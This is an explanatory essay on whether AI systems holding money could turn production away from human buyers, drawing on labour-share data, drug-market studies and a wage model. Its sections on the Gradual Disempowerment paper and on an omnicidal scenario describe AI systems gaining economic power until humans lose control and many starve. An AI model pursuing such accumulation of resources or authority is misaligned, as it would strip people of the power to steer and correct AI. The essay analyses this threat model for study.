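# AI systems as paying customers: purchasing power, job loss and whom markets serve

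## The argument and the economics behind it

In a market economy, firms make what buyers will pay for, and most people get their money from work. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about what would happen if AI systems did most of that work. They argue that most people would lose their wages, and that if AI systems also came to hold money and make contracts, they might become firms' best customers and firms might stop producing for people. This could happen without any AI system attacking anyone, as long as sellers kept selling to the highest bidder.

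A power company with ten megawatts of spare capacity will sell to a data centre that offers $90 per megawatt-hour over a housing estate that offers $60, even if the families on the estate will be cold all winter and the data centre wants the power to generate advertisements. The company sees only the bids, and a bid depends on both how badly the buyer wants the power and how much money the buyer has. A family that can spare only $70 cannot offer $90, however cold the flat is. If every family on the estate got a raise, the estate might outbid the data centre, although nobody there would need heat more than before. A factory owner who could use a free week on the production line to make either hearing aids or cooling pumps for servers faces the same choice, and will probably also sell to the higher bidder.

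Purchasing power, the money a buyer can spend, determines how much that buyer's wants count in a market. Today people hold nearly all of it, though very unequally, either directly or through the firms and governments that act for them. The argument is about what would happen if that changed.

### Final demand, derived demand and the workers' share

A household buys bread to eat. Economists call this final demand, which is spending on things the buyer wants for their own sake. The baker's spending on flour is derived demand, because the baker wants flour only to make bread. If people gave up bread, the baker would stop ordering flour, the miller would stop ordering wheat, and the farmer would need less fertiliser.

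Demand composition is how total spending is divided among kinds of goods and buyers. It can change a great deal while the total stays the same. For example, a country that spends a billion dollars less on groceries and a billion more on electrical transformers will have a different mix of factories after a few years.

The usual measure of the total is gross domestic product (GDP), which statisticians calculate by adding household consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. They leave out the baker's flour because the price of the loaf already includes it. They count the baker's oven as investment, even though the baker wants it for the same reason as the flour. A company's servers also count as investment. GDP can therefore grow because companies order more servers, even if households buy nothing extra, so we can't tell from rising GDP alone whom the economy is producing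 for.

The argument starts from two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of national income goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital and land, a proportion called the labour share. Together, these figures suggest a loop in which firms pay people to work and people spend the money on things they want from firms.

The 60% is out of date. *Fed's Barr* (Reuters, 2026), which reports a speech by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, put the labor share at 60% to 65% from the Second World War until early this century, and at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the same low in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The level also depends on what is measured. Employees' compensation alone was 49.6% of the whole economy's income in the third quarter,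 according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026).

Most of the fall in labour's share of income came before any language model could do office work, so AI cannot be its main cause. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the labour share of nonfarm business income falling from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, and it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. Barr himself said that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" of workers.

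The figures also show that consumer spending depends less on wages than the argument requires. Even if employees spent all of that 49.6%, with no tax taken out, they would cover only about seven-tenths of consumer spending. The rest has to come from pensions, dividends, self-employment earnings, government payments and borrowing. And while the labour share fell over six decades, consumer spending grew as a share of US GDP. Households can evidently keep spending for a long time as labour's share of national income falls, at least when the change is slow and most adults still have jobs.

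### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Firms follow the money. They produce for whoever can pay, and when the paying buyers change, the products change. (See "Medicines, household goods and working horses".)
2. Most people's money comes from work. (See "What job loss would do to human spending".)
3. If AI systems do the work, the money that used to pay for it goes to the owners of AI systems or to the AI systems themselves. ("What job loss would do to human spending" deals with the owners; "AI agents that spend money today" and "Whether an AI system may own property and make contracts" deal with the systems.)
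4. The new holders of the money spend it on different things: chips, energy, data and upkeep. (See "Memory chips and electricity" and "AI agents that spend money today".)
5. So production turns towards those things and away from what people buy. (See "Whether an economy could run without human buyers" and "A model in which machines crowd out human consumption".)

The "or" in the third step matters because the owners of AI systems are, for now, people and firms that belong to people. It is not obvious that these owners would spend their money on anything inhuman, but the amount spent on ordinary goods changes when the money goes to them. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives an example. On an island, everyone lives on fish and coconuts. Workers spend all their wages on the two, while the wealthy owners of the nets and ladders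 eat ten of each a day and want no more. Then somebody invents nets that work by themselves. The fishermen move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheap, and the workers may end up better off, because people are still needed to gather coconuts.

If a machine picks the coconuts too, the workers want as much food as before but have nothing to pay with. The nets could catch fish for everybody, but nobody who wants more fish can buy it. The owners, who have the money, are already full, so they will spend it on something else, such as more machines, land, or whatever they still lack. Demand composition has shifted a long way, even though no AI system on the island owns anything.

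The last step also rests on the unstated assumption that producing more for machines leaves less for people. This is true only where the two compete for something scarce. If an economy doubles its output of both chips and bread, people who eat bread are not harmed. The conclusion holds only if there is a bottleneck, such as the one behind the current shortage of memory chips, or if people's purchasing power falls so steeply that growth cannot make up for it.

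### *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt either with people misusing AI, for a cyberattack or a new pathogen, or with an AI system that hides its own aims and then suddenly tries to seize power. The paper describes a disaster that could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities and without anyone plotting it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. AI could end that dependence, and deliberate steering would then lose much of its force.

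People influence the economy both as buyers and as workers. The paper uses coffee as an example of buyers' influence. Because people like coffee and pay for it, farmers grow it, shippers carry it and cafés serve it without a government directing them. People have influence as workers because firms cannot operate without them, so employers have to offer terms that somebody will accept. Workers then spend their wages on goods such as coffee, so a person who loses influence as a worker soon has less influence as a buyer.

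Earlier machines did not break this loop, because each did only some kinds of work. Hand-weavers who lost their jobs to the power loom could still do many things that no loom could. A system that can do most mental work would also compete with displaced workers in each occupation they tried next. The paper's whole economic argument depends on AI becoming that general, and whether it will is an empirical question.

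Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms would go along with this mostly because of competition. If AI systems come to make faster and better decisions about investment, supplies and prices, a firm that requires a manager's signature for each decision will lose ground to one that does not. Firms will therefore keep handing over authority, perhaps until some have no human managers left. Investors will also push firms towards AI because its labour is easy to expand. Raising and training one engineer takes twenty-odd years, while another copy of a trained model costs only the computing power to run it.

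Law may not slow this down much, since legislators and regulators move more slowly than the technology. The last incentive comes from expectations. If students, parents and employers think human skills are about to lose their value, they will invest less in them, and people will fall behind sooner.

These incentives seem real, and the competitive one is hard to avoid without rules that bind every firm at once. They give firms reasons to buy AI systems or let them make decisions, but they don't give anyone a reason to let an AI system keep the proceeds. Even a company with no human managers has shareholders, and the profits belong to them. The paper argues from incentives and has no formal model, so it explains why money might stop going to workers much better than it explains how money would stop going to people altogether.

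The paper distinguishes a relative loss, in which people can buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, from an absolute loss, in which they can buy less than before. Suppose the share people can buy falls from 95% to 19%, a fivefold drop. If total output meanwhile grows tenfold, people can buy twice as much as before, and their loss is only relative. If output only doubles, they can buy two-fifths as much as before, and the loss is absolute. People are worse off in absolute terms when their share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows.

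That rule is too optimistic for goods whose supply cannot grow. Economists call land a fixed factor for this reason, and energy is close to one in the short run. If every buyer, human or machine, spends the same share of its budget on land, people with 19% of the money get 19% of the land, even if the output of everything else rises tenfold. When their share of purchasing power falls, they therefore lose land in absolute terms. Food requires land, and housing requires both land and energy, so people could have plenty of software and films and still struggle to afford food. Kulveit and colleagues treat a failure to meet basic needs as the extreme case. They also describe a loss that would not show up in budgets, in which markets become too fast and complex for people to regulate them or make informed choices in them.

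The most natural reply is political. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes corporations run by AI systems, responds to the worry that such corporations would hasten disempowerment. It argues that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway, that governments can redistribute the gains, perhaps focusing on people who lose their jobs to automation, and that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. If people voted to tax the output of AI systems and redistribute the proceeds, they would regain purchasing power even if no jobs returned.

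The two papers disagree about whether people can keep political power after losing economic power. Kulveit and colleagues expect power in one part of society to spread to the others, because wealth buys political influence and a state that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has less reason to respond to them. If they are right, the remedy works while people still have economic power and gets harder to use as they lose it. If political power does not depend on economic power, the reply in *How to Count AIs* is strong, because the economy needs only to produce the wealth and voters can decide where it goes.

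### Three things an AI system can be in a market

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the phrase "AI demand" for three different relationships between AI systems and money.

An AI input is a system whose chips, power and upkeep a firm or person pays for, as with any other machine. When an insurer runs a model to read its claims, it buys the servers and electricity, so the insurer, not the model, is the server maker's customer. Mao (2025), in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, points out that national accounts now treat everything AI systems use up as business investment or intermediate goods.

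A proxy agent spends a person's or firm's money on their behalf. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes software agents that search, negotiate, sign up to deals and send and receive money, always for a human or corporate principal. In one example, an agent compiles price lists for a person who wants a gas grill and whose money will pay for it. The person may leave some preferences unstated, and the agent may misread others, so some purchases will serve nobody very well. The buyer pays for those mistakes, as they would with a careless human broker.

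An AI owner controls its own money and spends it for ends that no person has set. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario with such owners, written for readers who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. In the scenario, robots enter the workforce in 2030 as legal persons with their own earnings and soon become the world's main producers and consumers, while people become a minority of customers. Landowners earn more from solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than from crops, food runs short, and most of the remaining people starve. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows how the five steps could lead to an absolute loss without anyone intending harm.

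Sellers will not always know which kind of buyer they have. An order for a hundred hours of computing time may look the same whether it came from a person's agent or an AI system with its own account. The term AI client covers any AI system that a seller treats as its customer, whether a proxy agent or an AI owner. A growing number of AI clients would change how firms advertise and set prices, but it would not by itself show that any purchasing power had passed from people to AI systems.

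Writers who mean to describe AI owners can end up describing AI workers with business expenses. Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, imagines AI systems that earn cryptocurrency as contractors and spend it on energy, memory, network access and processing power, so that technology companies no longer need human customers. But these systems buy such things to do better work for corporations, more like self-employed drivers buying petrol than households buying bread. They may hold the money, but nothing in his account gives them a purpose of their own to spend it on, and someone further down the supply chain still has to want what the corporations sell.

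### Does AI spending always end with a person?

An economist's first objection is likely to be that machines do not want anything for its own sake. A data centre buys power because firms rent its servers, the firms rent them because they have customers, and at the end of the chain somebody wants to watch a film or get over an illness. On this view, all AI demand is derived demand, and if people could no longer pay, orders for chips would disappear along with other demand. Shahidi and colleagues explicitly describe the demand for AI agents as derived. The old quip that robots do not buy cars, which Mao attributes to the union leader Walter Reuther in conversation with Henry Ford, makes a similar point.

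The objection is correct for AI inputs and for proxy agents that do what they are told. These make up most of what people now call AI demand. The objection could fail in two ways.

The first is the arrival of real AI owners. If an AI system had a project of its own and the money to pay for it, its spending would be final demand, even if it didn't enjoy films or dinners. Some people put their fortunes into rockets because they want to see rockets fly, and that spending is final demand whether or not it ever turns a profit.

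Whether demand is final or derived depends on who holds the money and what they want it for, not on the goods themselves. Bread that a slaveholder bought for the people he enslaved was a cost of running the plantation, but the same bread was final consumption when those people were free and bought it with their wages. So AI systems' electricity now counts as an input because of who owns the systems and what the owners want from them. The objection would fail on these grounds only if AI systems had legal or practical control of money, ends that no person gave them, and enough income to matter.

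In the second way, which needs no AI owner, the chain might never reach an end because firms keep selling to other firms and putting the profits into more machines. Past booms of this sort have collapsed. Mao's explanation is that investment stops when it no longer yields a return, and until now returns have depended on people turning new goods into further growth. The car, for example, raised output mainly by moving people around. If AI systems could invent things and put the inventions to use, they might take over that role, and the machine sector could grow for a long time while shops closed.

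Mao makes a plausible case that such production could continue but does not explain what it would be for. A profit is a claim on output that some owner can eventually spend. If the owners are people who mean to spend it one day, demand still derives from human consumption, though with a very long delay. That link breaks only if the owners never spend their profits or lose the power to do so. Mao thinks they could lose that power, since ownership of shares lasts only as long as others agree to honour it. The economist Anton Korinek has asked in formal terms what would make an economy serve machines (see "Whether an economy could run without human buyers").

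Even when the objection holds and AI spending ends with a person, it may also end with very few people. In the power company example, the data centre's $90 could come, through four or five contracts, from a billionaire who wants a yacht designed. That demand is derived and ends in human consumption, as the objection requires, but the families on the estate are still cold. For most people, the loss of wages and narrow ownership of machines could be enough to cause the harm in the argument.

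Mao lists some signs that an economy is moving this way: household consumption falls as a share of GDP, unemployment is high while inflation is low and growth is healthy, and profits rise because firms sell more to one another and spend less on staff. At the end of 2026, the United States shows one part of this pattern, with corporate profits at a record share of the economy, according to the International Business Times. But profits can reach a record for many reasons. Consumers still buy around 70% of GDP and few workers have been displaced so far, so the signs that would point to AI in particular have yet to appear.

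## Medicines, household goods and working horses: when production followed the money

The first step of the argument is that firms produce for whoever can pay. Economists have tested this on human buyers. Medicines are an especially good test because new drugs are easy to count, and because how badly people need a drug often has little to do with how much they can pay for it.

### New drugs for an ageing country

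Comparing drug sales with drug launches does little to show whether larger markets lead to more new drugs. A big market for heart drugs may encourage companies to develop more of them, but it may also exist because earlier heart drugs worked. To tell these apart, researchers need a change in market size that the companies did not cause. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used the ageing of the American baby boomers, which drug companies had little influence over. This unusually large generation was mostly under 30 in the 1970s and mostly between 30 and 60 in the 1990s.

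The two economists sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories. From a survey of about 28,000 people a year, they worked out what fraction of its income each age group spent on each category. They then held these fractions fixed and let only the incomes of the age groups change, so that the potential market for category *c* in period *t* was

$$M_{ct}=\sum_a u_{ca}\, i_{at}$$

where $u_{ca}$ is the fraction of income that age group *a* spends on the category and $i_{at}$ is that group's total income. Suppose people under 30 spend 0.1% of their income on some type of drug and people between 30 and 60 spend 0.4%. If the younger group earns $1 trillion and the older group $2 trillion, the potential market is $9 billion. If ageing then moves half a trillion dollars of income from the younger group to the older one, the potential market grows to $10.5 billion, although nobody's prescriptions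 have changed and no new drug has come out.

Acemoglu and Linn compared these potential markets with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1970 and 2000. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in it grew by about 4%, with a margin of error from roughly 1.6% to 6%. The effect was about as large for drugs whose active ingredient was new to the US market.

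Much of the surprisingly large rise in new drugs, about 4% for every 1% rise in the potential market, comes from how the market was measured. In a separate survey of doctors, actual drug use also rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in the potential market, so new drugs grew roughly in proportion to the actual market.

They also checked whether drug companies were responding to medical need. For each category, they added up the years of life that Americans lost by dying of the relevant diseases before 65. This measure had no significant effect on the number of new drugs, and adding it to the analysis hardly changed the effect of market size. Drug companies seem to be in much the same position as the power company in the previous section, which sees only bids.

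The finding is mainly about which drugs companies develop, and much less about how many. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped controlling for changes over time that affected all drugs alike, the effect fell from about 4% to 0.2%, though they warn that other trends may explain part of the drop. This fits the argument about AI, which is more about the composition of demand than its total.

The result for non-generic drugs loses statistical significance if small categories count as much as large ones, or if antibiotics are left out. Acemoglu and Linn also found no significant link between the size of the US market and pharmaceutical patents, which they call a puzzle.

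Later work suggests a weaker response. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) used sales data from fourteen countries, with figures on deaths and national income to isolate the effect of demand. They found that a market 10% larger brings only about 2.3% more new drugs. They describe Acemoglu and Linn's estimate as markedly higher than others in the literature, which are typically around 5%. Even when converted to the actual market, that estimate is about four times as large as theirs.

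On the lower estimate, if a group of patients lost half its spending power, companies would develop about 15% fewer new drugs for it. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the response might be so weak because a bigger market attracts more competitors, which cuts each one's profit margin, and because companies have usually tried the best ideas first. Both reasons could apply to other industries. So firms do seem to develop more new products for groups with more to spend, but perhaps quite slowly and less than proportionally.

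### Diseases of people who cannot pay

The baby boomers had money at every age, so drug companies were only moving from one group of paying customers to another. Many people with tropical diseases have almost no money. In *Drug Development For Neglected Diseases* (2002), Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues counted 1,393 drugs with new active substances that reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Only 13 were for tropical diseases and three for tuberculosis, about 1% of the total, although these diseases caused 11.4% of the world's burden of illness.

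Trouiller and colleagues measured the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years, which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they spend ill or disabled. For each million of these years, the world spent $307 million on drugs for non-infectious lung diseases and $3 million on drugs for tropical diseases. Companies launched 1.44 new drugs per million years for the lung diseases and 0.10 for the tropical ones. Spending differed about a hundredfold and new drugs about fourteenfold, so here too new drugs were more numerous where spending was higher, but less than proportionally.

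Difficulty of treatment doesn't seem to explain why tropical diseases got so few new drugs. Trouiller and colleagues point out that scientists knew more about the parasites that cause sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis than about any others, yet almost no products came of it. HIV is an even better comparison, because it was also an infectious disease with most of its burden in poor countries, but it had patients in rich countries as well. It got 20 antiretroviral drugs within about 15 years, which Trouiller and colleagues credit to political commitment in wealthy countries and the high returns that companies expected there.

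Tropical medicine also fits this pattern. Most of the older tropical drugs date from the first part of the twentieth century, when colonial powers wanted them. Research dwindled as Western interests moved elsewhere, because the buyers had gone even though the parasites remained.

Little changed in the following decade. Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, used a broader list of 49 diseases, which made up about 11% of the world's disease burden, and found that 37 of 850 new products were for these diseases. Only four of the 336 products with new active substances were for them, again about 1%. Cancer, which caused about 5% of the burden, got 24% of the new substances.

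Most of the 37 products were new uses, combinations or forms of existing drugs, and regional generic companies or public manufacturers registered 30 of them. Firms seem willing to serve poor buyers when it costs little, but those buyers can't pay for the expensive search for new drugs.

Money does not fully explain which drugs are developed, though. Malan, Lasseur and colleagues (2024), in *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*, studied the names that companies registered with the World Health Organization for new drug substances between 1953 and 2022. They conclude that research still does not match the needs of poorer countries. But they also found a large decline in new substances for heart disease, a leading cause of illness in rich countries. One explanation they offer is that cheap treatments for chronic diseases already work fairly well, so a new drug has less to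 add. Buyers with plenty of money can still see few new products if the old ones are good enough.

### What the donors' money bought

If a lack of money keeps companies away from the diseases of the poor, giving poor patients more purchasing power should bring companies back. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation tried this by pledging $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus. This bacterium was then killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year.

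An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidise a product before its makers have invested in it. Without such a promise, once a vaccine company has built its factory, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of running it, because the company has already spent the money to build it. A company that expects this will build a factory that is too small, or none at all.

The donors' contracts lasted ten years and capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The planners expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, and each company could claim a share of the fund equal to the share of those doses it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year could therefore claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million, which it received as an extra payment on its early doses. The donors tied the money to capacity because, with only a fixed subsidy per dose, a single supplier could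 have run a small factory and still collected the whole fund, just more slowly.

Pfizer and GSK signed the first contracts in 2010. Gavi, the alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, ran the scheme. Gavi's 2019 annual report, *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*, states that Gavi bought 7 million doses in 2010, 58 million in 2012 and 161 million in 2019. By then, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine, and Gavi projected that more than 225 million children had received it. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020) reports that the Serum Institute of India offered a new version at $2 a dose in 2020.

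The $1.5 billion was only part of the purchasing power. In 2019 Gavi paid $448 million for the vaccine, of which $74 million came from the commitment's fund and the rest from Gavi's general budget, which pays the ordinary price of the doses. So companies were responding to a large, steady buyer as well as to a subsidy.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design it, say they have no valid counterfactual. Their best available comparison is between the pneumococcal vaccine and the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that if it had caught up only as fast as it did for rotavirus, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal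 vaccine. But the two vaccines may have differed in other ways, and reviewers for The Unjournal thought the estimates needed more robustness checks.

According to Gavi's summary of the final evaluation, the commitment increased supply by making manufacturers more confident that somebody would buy their doses. However, the evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines. It also found serious shortages in the first three or four years, weak price competition, and a fair chance that demand would have been high anyway.

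The lack of new research is not very surprising. When the donors made their pledge, a vaccine for the strains common in rich countries was already on sale, and versions for poorer countries were in late trials. The pledge mostly paid for factories and doses, which was its main purpose.

The price was also controversial. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the negotiators knew too little about production costs and that a lower price might still have attracted the companies. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, but argue that offering too little, and leaving children without a vaccine, is much worse than offering too much. On their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse $2.

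Another scheme shows how literally companies can respond to financial incentives. Since 2007, the United States has given a voucher to companies that win FDA approval for a drug or vaccine against a neglected tropical disease. Companies can use the voucher to get a faster review for a different product, or sell it, typically for around $100 million in recent years. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) examined all 14 vouchers awarded up to 2024 and found that the programme mostly rewarded companies for filing paperwork on old treatments.

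Knight Therapeutics earned a voucher for miltefosine, a treatment for leishmaniasis, 12 years after India had approved the drug. Knight sold the voucher for $125 million, while several countries continued to have shortages of miltefosine. Results were better for some other drugs, such as the tuberculosis treatment bedaquiline, which has since reached about 800,000 patients. But the voucher scheme rewarded American approval rather than supply, whereas the vaccine donors paid for doses and received them.

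These schemes bear on the most natural reply to the argument about AI, which is that governments could give people purchasing power after AI had taken their jobs. The vaccine commitment suggests that firms would respond to this purchasing power whether or not buyers had earned it. But donors controlled the vaccine money, and they, rather than the children's families, chose the disease, the price and the number of years. The MSF Access Campaign worried that countries would be unable to afford even the basic price once Gavi's support ended. People who depended on government payments in an automated economy would have a similar worry, although they could at least vote on the payments.

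### New groceries for richer households

Drugs are unusual products because insurers and governments pay for many of them and development takes more than a decade, but Xavier Jaravel's *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2019) found a similar pattern in ordinary American shops. Jaravel used data from households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases to track what rich and poor families bought and how prices changed from 2004 to 2015. Prices rose about 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, a gap of about 7% over eleven years.

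In Jaravel's explanation, as the number of high-income households grew, firms introduced more new products of the kinds those households liked. The new products competed with existing ones, so the existing products' prices rose more slowly too. Firms innovated less in the products poor households bought, and those products faced less new competition.

As with drugs, causation could run the other way, because people may buy more of a product after firms improve it. Jaravel dealt with this much as Acemoglu and Linn had. He looked at which age and income groups bought each kind of product, then used national changes in the sizes of those groups to predict where demand would grow. Where these changes raised demand, more new products appeared and inflation was lower for existing products.

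This is the reverse of the power company example, where a new bidder makes electricity more expensive for everyone else. Electricity supply is hard to increase at short notice, but a food company can put another sauce on the shelf within a year or so. When supply can grow, extra demand may eventually make a product cheaper. People who lose purchasing power could then be hurt both by having less money and by firms putting less effort into improving the things they buy and making them cheaper.

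The study covers groceries and other goods sold in shops, but not rent, medical care or most services. It shows only a relative loss, because poor families may still have been able to buy as much as before. The buyers were also all human, so many of the products were useful to both rich and poor families. A family on a low income can buy last year's fancy yoghurt once it gets cheaper, but would have little use for a cheaper cooling pump for servers.

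### Horses on American farms

Horses never bought anything, but American farmers once used a lot of land to feed them. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode describe what happened to these horses in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), a study of how tractors spread through American farming between 1910 and 1960. American farms had about 24 million horses and mules in 1910, and the number rose slightly over the next few years. At the peak, they ate the crops from around 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of all harvested cropland.

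By 1960 only about 3 million of the animals were left on farms, and growing their feed took about 5 million acres. The number of tractors had grown from about a thousand to more than 4 million. Tractors ran on fuel instead of oats, so farmers could use much of the land that had fed working animals to grow crops for people or for the cattle, pigs and chickens they ate.

Farmers used land to grow oats for horses as long as the horses' work paid for their feed. The horses pulled the plough, and the farmers sold the wheat. The demand for oats was therefore a derived demand, and it disappeared when a tractor could pull the plough for less. This didn't require anyone to dislike horses. Farmers sold some of them for slaughter, bred fewer foals, and let the rest grow old.

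The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which people would have employed horses, but that wage fell below the cost of feeding them. The same could happen to human workers. People may still have jobs even if AI is better at everything, because AI systems will have more valuable things to do, as economists often say. But those jobs may not pay enough to live on.

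AI systems that firms use as inputs are in much the same position as the horses, since their owners would switch them off if their work no longer covered the cost of their electricity. The horses also show that animals or machines can use a large part of a scarce resource without owning anything. A quarter of the harvest went to the horses, and people accepted this because the horses helped to grow the rest.

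Two differences weaken the comparison between horses and AI systems. Horses could do only a few kinds of work, and a farm needed only so many of them, which limited how much land they could use. An AI system that could do most kinds of work would have no such obvious limit. Horses also never owned property. If a horse had owned its field, it could have kept eating the oats grown there after the tractor arrived, and a farmer would have needed its agreement to plant wheat instead. An AI system that owned property would be in that position, and we can't learn from the history of horses how markets would treat it.

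In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that workers might lose their importance in production as horses had. But people, unlike horses, own houses, savings and pensions. They can also learn a new trade, move to another town, or vote for payments to replace lost wages. If firms follow the money, this is some comfort, because a person who loses a job but keeps an income is still a customer.

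In some respects, though, people could be worse off than the horses were. The switch to tractors took about half a century, much longer than a horse lives, so farmers could shrink the herd largely by breeding fewer animals. If AI replaced workers over ten years, most of those who lost their jobs would still need food and housing for decades.

Property and votes also protect only the people who have them, as American farming showed in the 1930s. When farm prices collapsed, farmers had enough political influence to get help, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 paid them to leave some land unplanted. In the cotton-growing South, much of this money went to landowners. Many landowners then needed fewer sharecroppers, the tenants who worked the land for a share of the crop, and some put the payments towards tractors. The sharecroppers who had to leave owned no land, and many of them, especially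 Black sharecroppers, could not vote.

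## What job loss would do to human spending

When an employer replaces workers with AI, the money that used to pay their wages goes to others, such as shareholders, customers (through lower prices), or the company that supplies the AI. What firms sell next depends on what these recipients want and how much of the money they spend.

### Where the saved wages go

Suppose an insurer pays 100 claims handlers $50,000 a year each, or $5 million in all, and then finds an AI service that will do the same work for $1 million a year. At first, the $4 million it saves is extra profit, which shareholders can spend or invest. If other insurers buy the same service, they will probably cut premiums to compete for customers, and much of the $4 million will go to policyholders. The AI company will spend part of its $1 million on chips, electricity and engineers.

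The claims handlers have lost $5 million in wages between them. If half of them find jobs at $40,000 and the rest find nothing, they will earn $2 million between them, and the restaurants and car dealers near their old office will lose sales. The shareholders and policyholders have gained, but they may live elsewhere and want other things.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) note that new tasks and occupations have largely offset past automation, which economists call the reinstatement effect. But they cite research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace. Even when the economy recovers, workers who lose their jobs tend to suffer large and lasting falls in earnings.

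### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year, measured in goods rather than dollars so that the figures already account for any fall in prices. Workers receive 60 units in wages and owners of capital receive the other 40. Workers spend 95% of their income on consumption, and owners spend 50%. AI then doubles output to 200 units but cuts workers' share from 60% to 20%.

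| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |
| Workers' consumption | 57 | 38 |
| Owners' consumption | 20 | 80 |
| All human consumption | 77 | 118 |
| Output that nobody consumes | 23 | 82 |

People's total consumption rises by about half, although it falls from 77% of output to 59%. But workers consume a third less than before. Owners' share of consumer spending grows from about a quarter to about two-thirds, so a shop that once depended on workers would do better to stock what owners like.

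The remaining 41% of output is investment in things like data centres, power stations, robots and warehouses, since this economy has no government or foreign trade. When one owner saves by buying shares from another, no output is used up, because the seller now has the money and must either spend or save it. Savings buy output only when somebody builds something. Here they have to pay for 82 units of building, up from 23, so firms that make industrial equipment would boom. People still own all of this equipment, so the demand for it is still derived demand.

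The workers' loss depends heavily on output growth, capital ownership and taxes. If output tripled to 300 units instead of doubling, a labour share of 20% would give workers the same 60 units as before. If output only doubled but workers held a quarter of the capital from the start, their total income would rise from 70 to 80 units despite the fall in wages. With the same doubling, a 12.5% tax on capital income would raise 20 units, enough to replace the lost wages.

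### An economy in which wages fall behind but do not fall

The example assumes that wages drop. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, works out where wages would end up if AI could do every kind of work. His model assumes that we reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do any useful work with enough computing power (compute), including physical work through robots. It also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

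He accepts that some people, such as a good human therapist, might be extremely hard to replace, but he thinks it could be done with enough compute. That is debatable, because people sometimes want a human specifically. They still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have played better for decades.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. If the amount of this work didn't increase, each additional hour of it would become enormously valuable. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests this might include crafts, hospitality, literature and customer support, and perhaps the work of academic economists.

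In this model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. Suppose only people delivered parcels. As compute grew, factories would make more and more goods, but the number of drivers would stay the same. Each delivery would become so valuable that automating it would be worth the compute, however much it took. People may keep some supplementary work for good, because the compute needed to automate it would always be more useful elsewhere.

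Once compute does part of every kind of bottleneck work, an employer will value workers by the compute they save. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

$$Y = A\Bigl(Q+\sum_s c_s H_s\Bigr)$$

where $Q$ is the economy's total compute, $A$ is the output from one unit of compute, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the compute it would take to replace one of them in the work that is hardest to replicate. Each of these people earns $A c_s$. If replacing an electrician for an hour takes compute that could otherwise have produced $40 worth of goods, the electrician earns $40 an hour. People in supplementary work that firms leave to humans earn less than it would cost to replace them, since firms would otherwise automate that work too.

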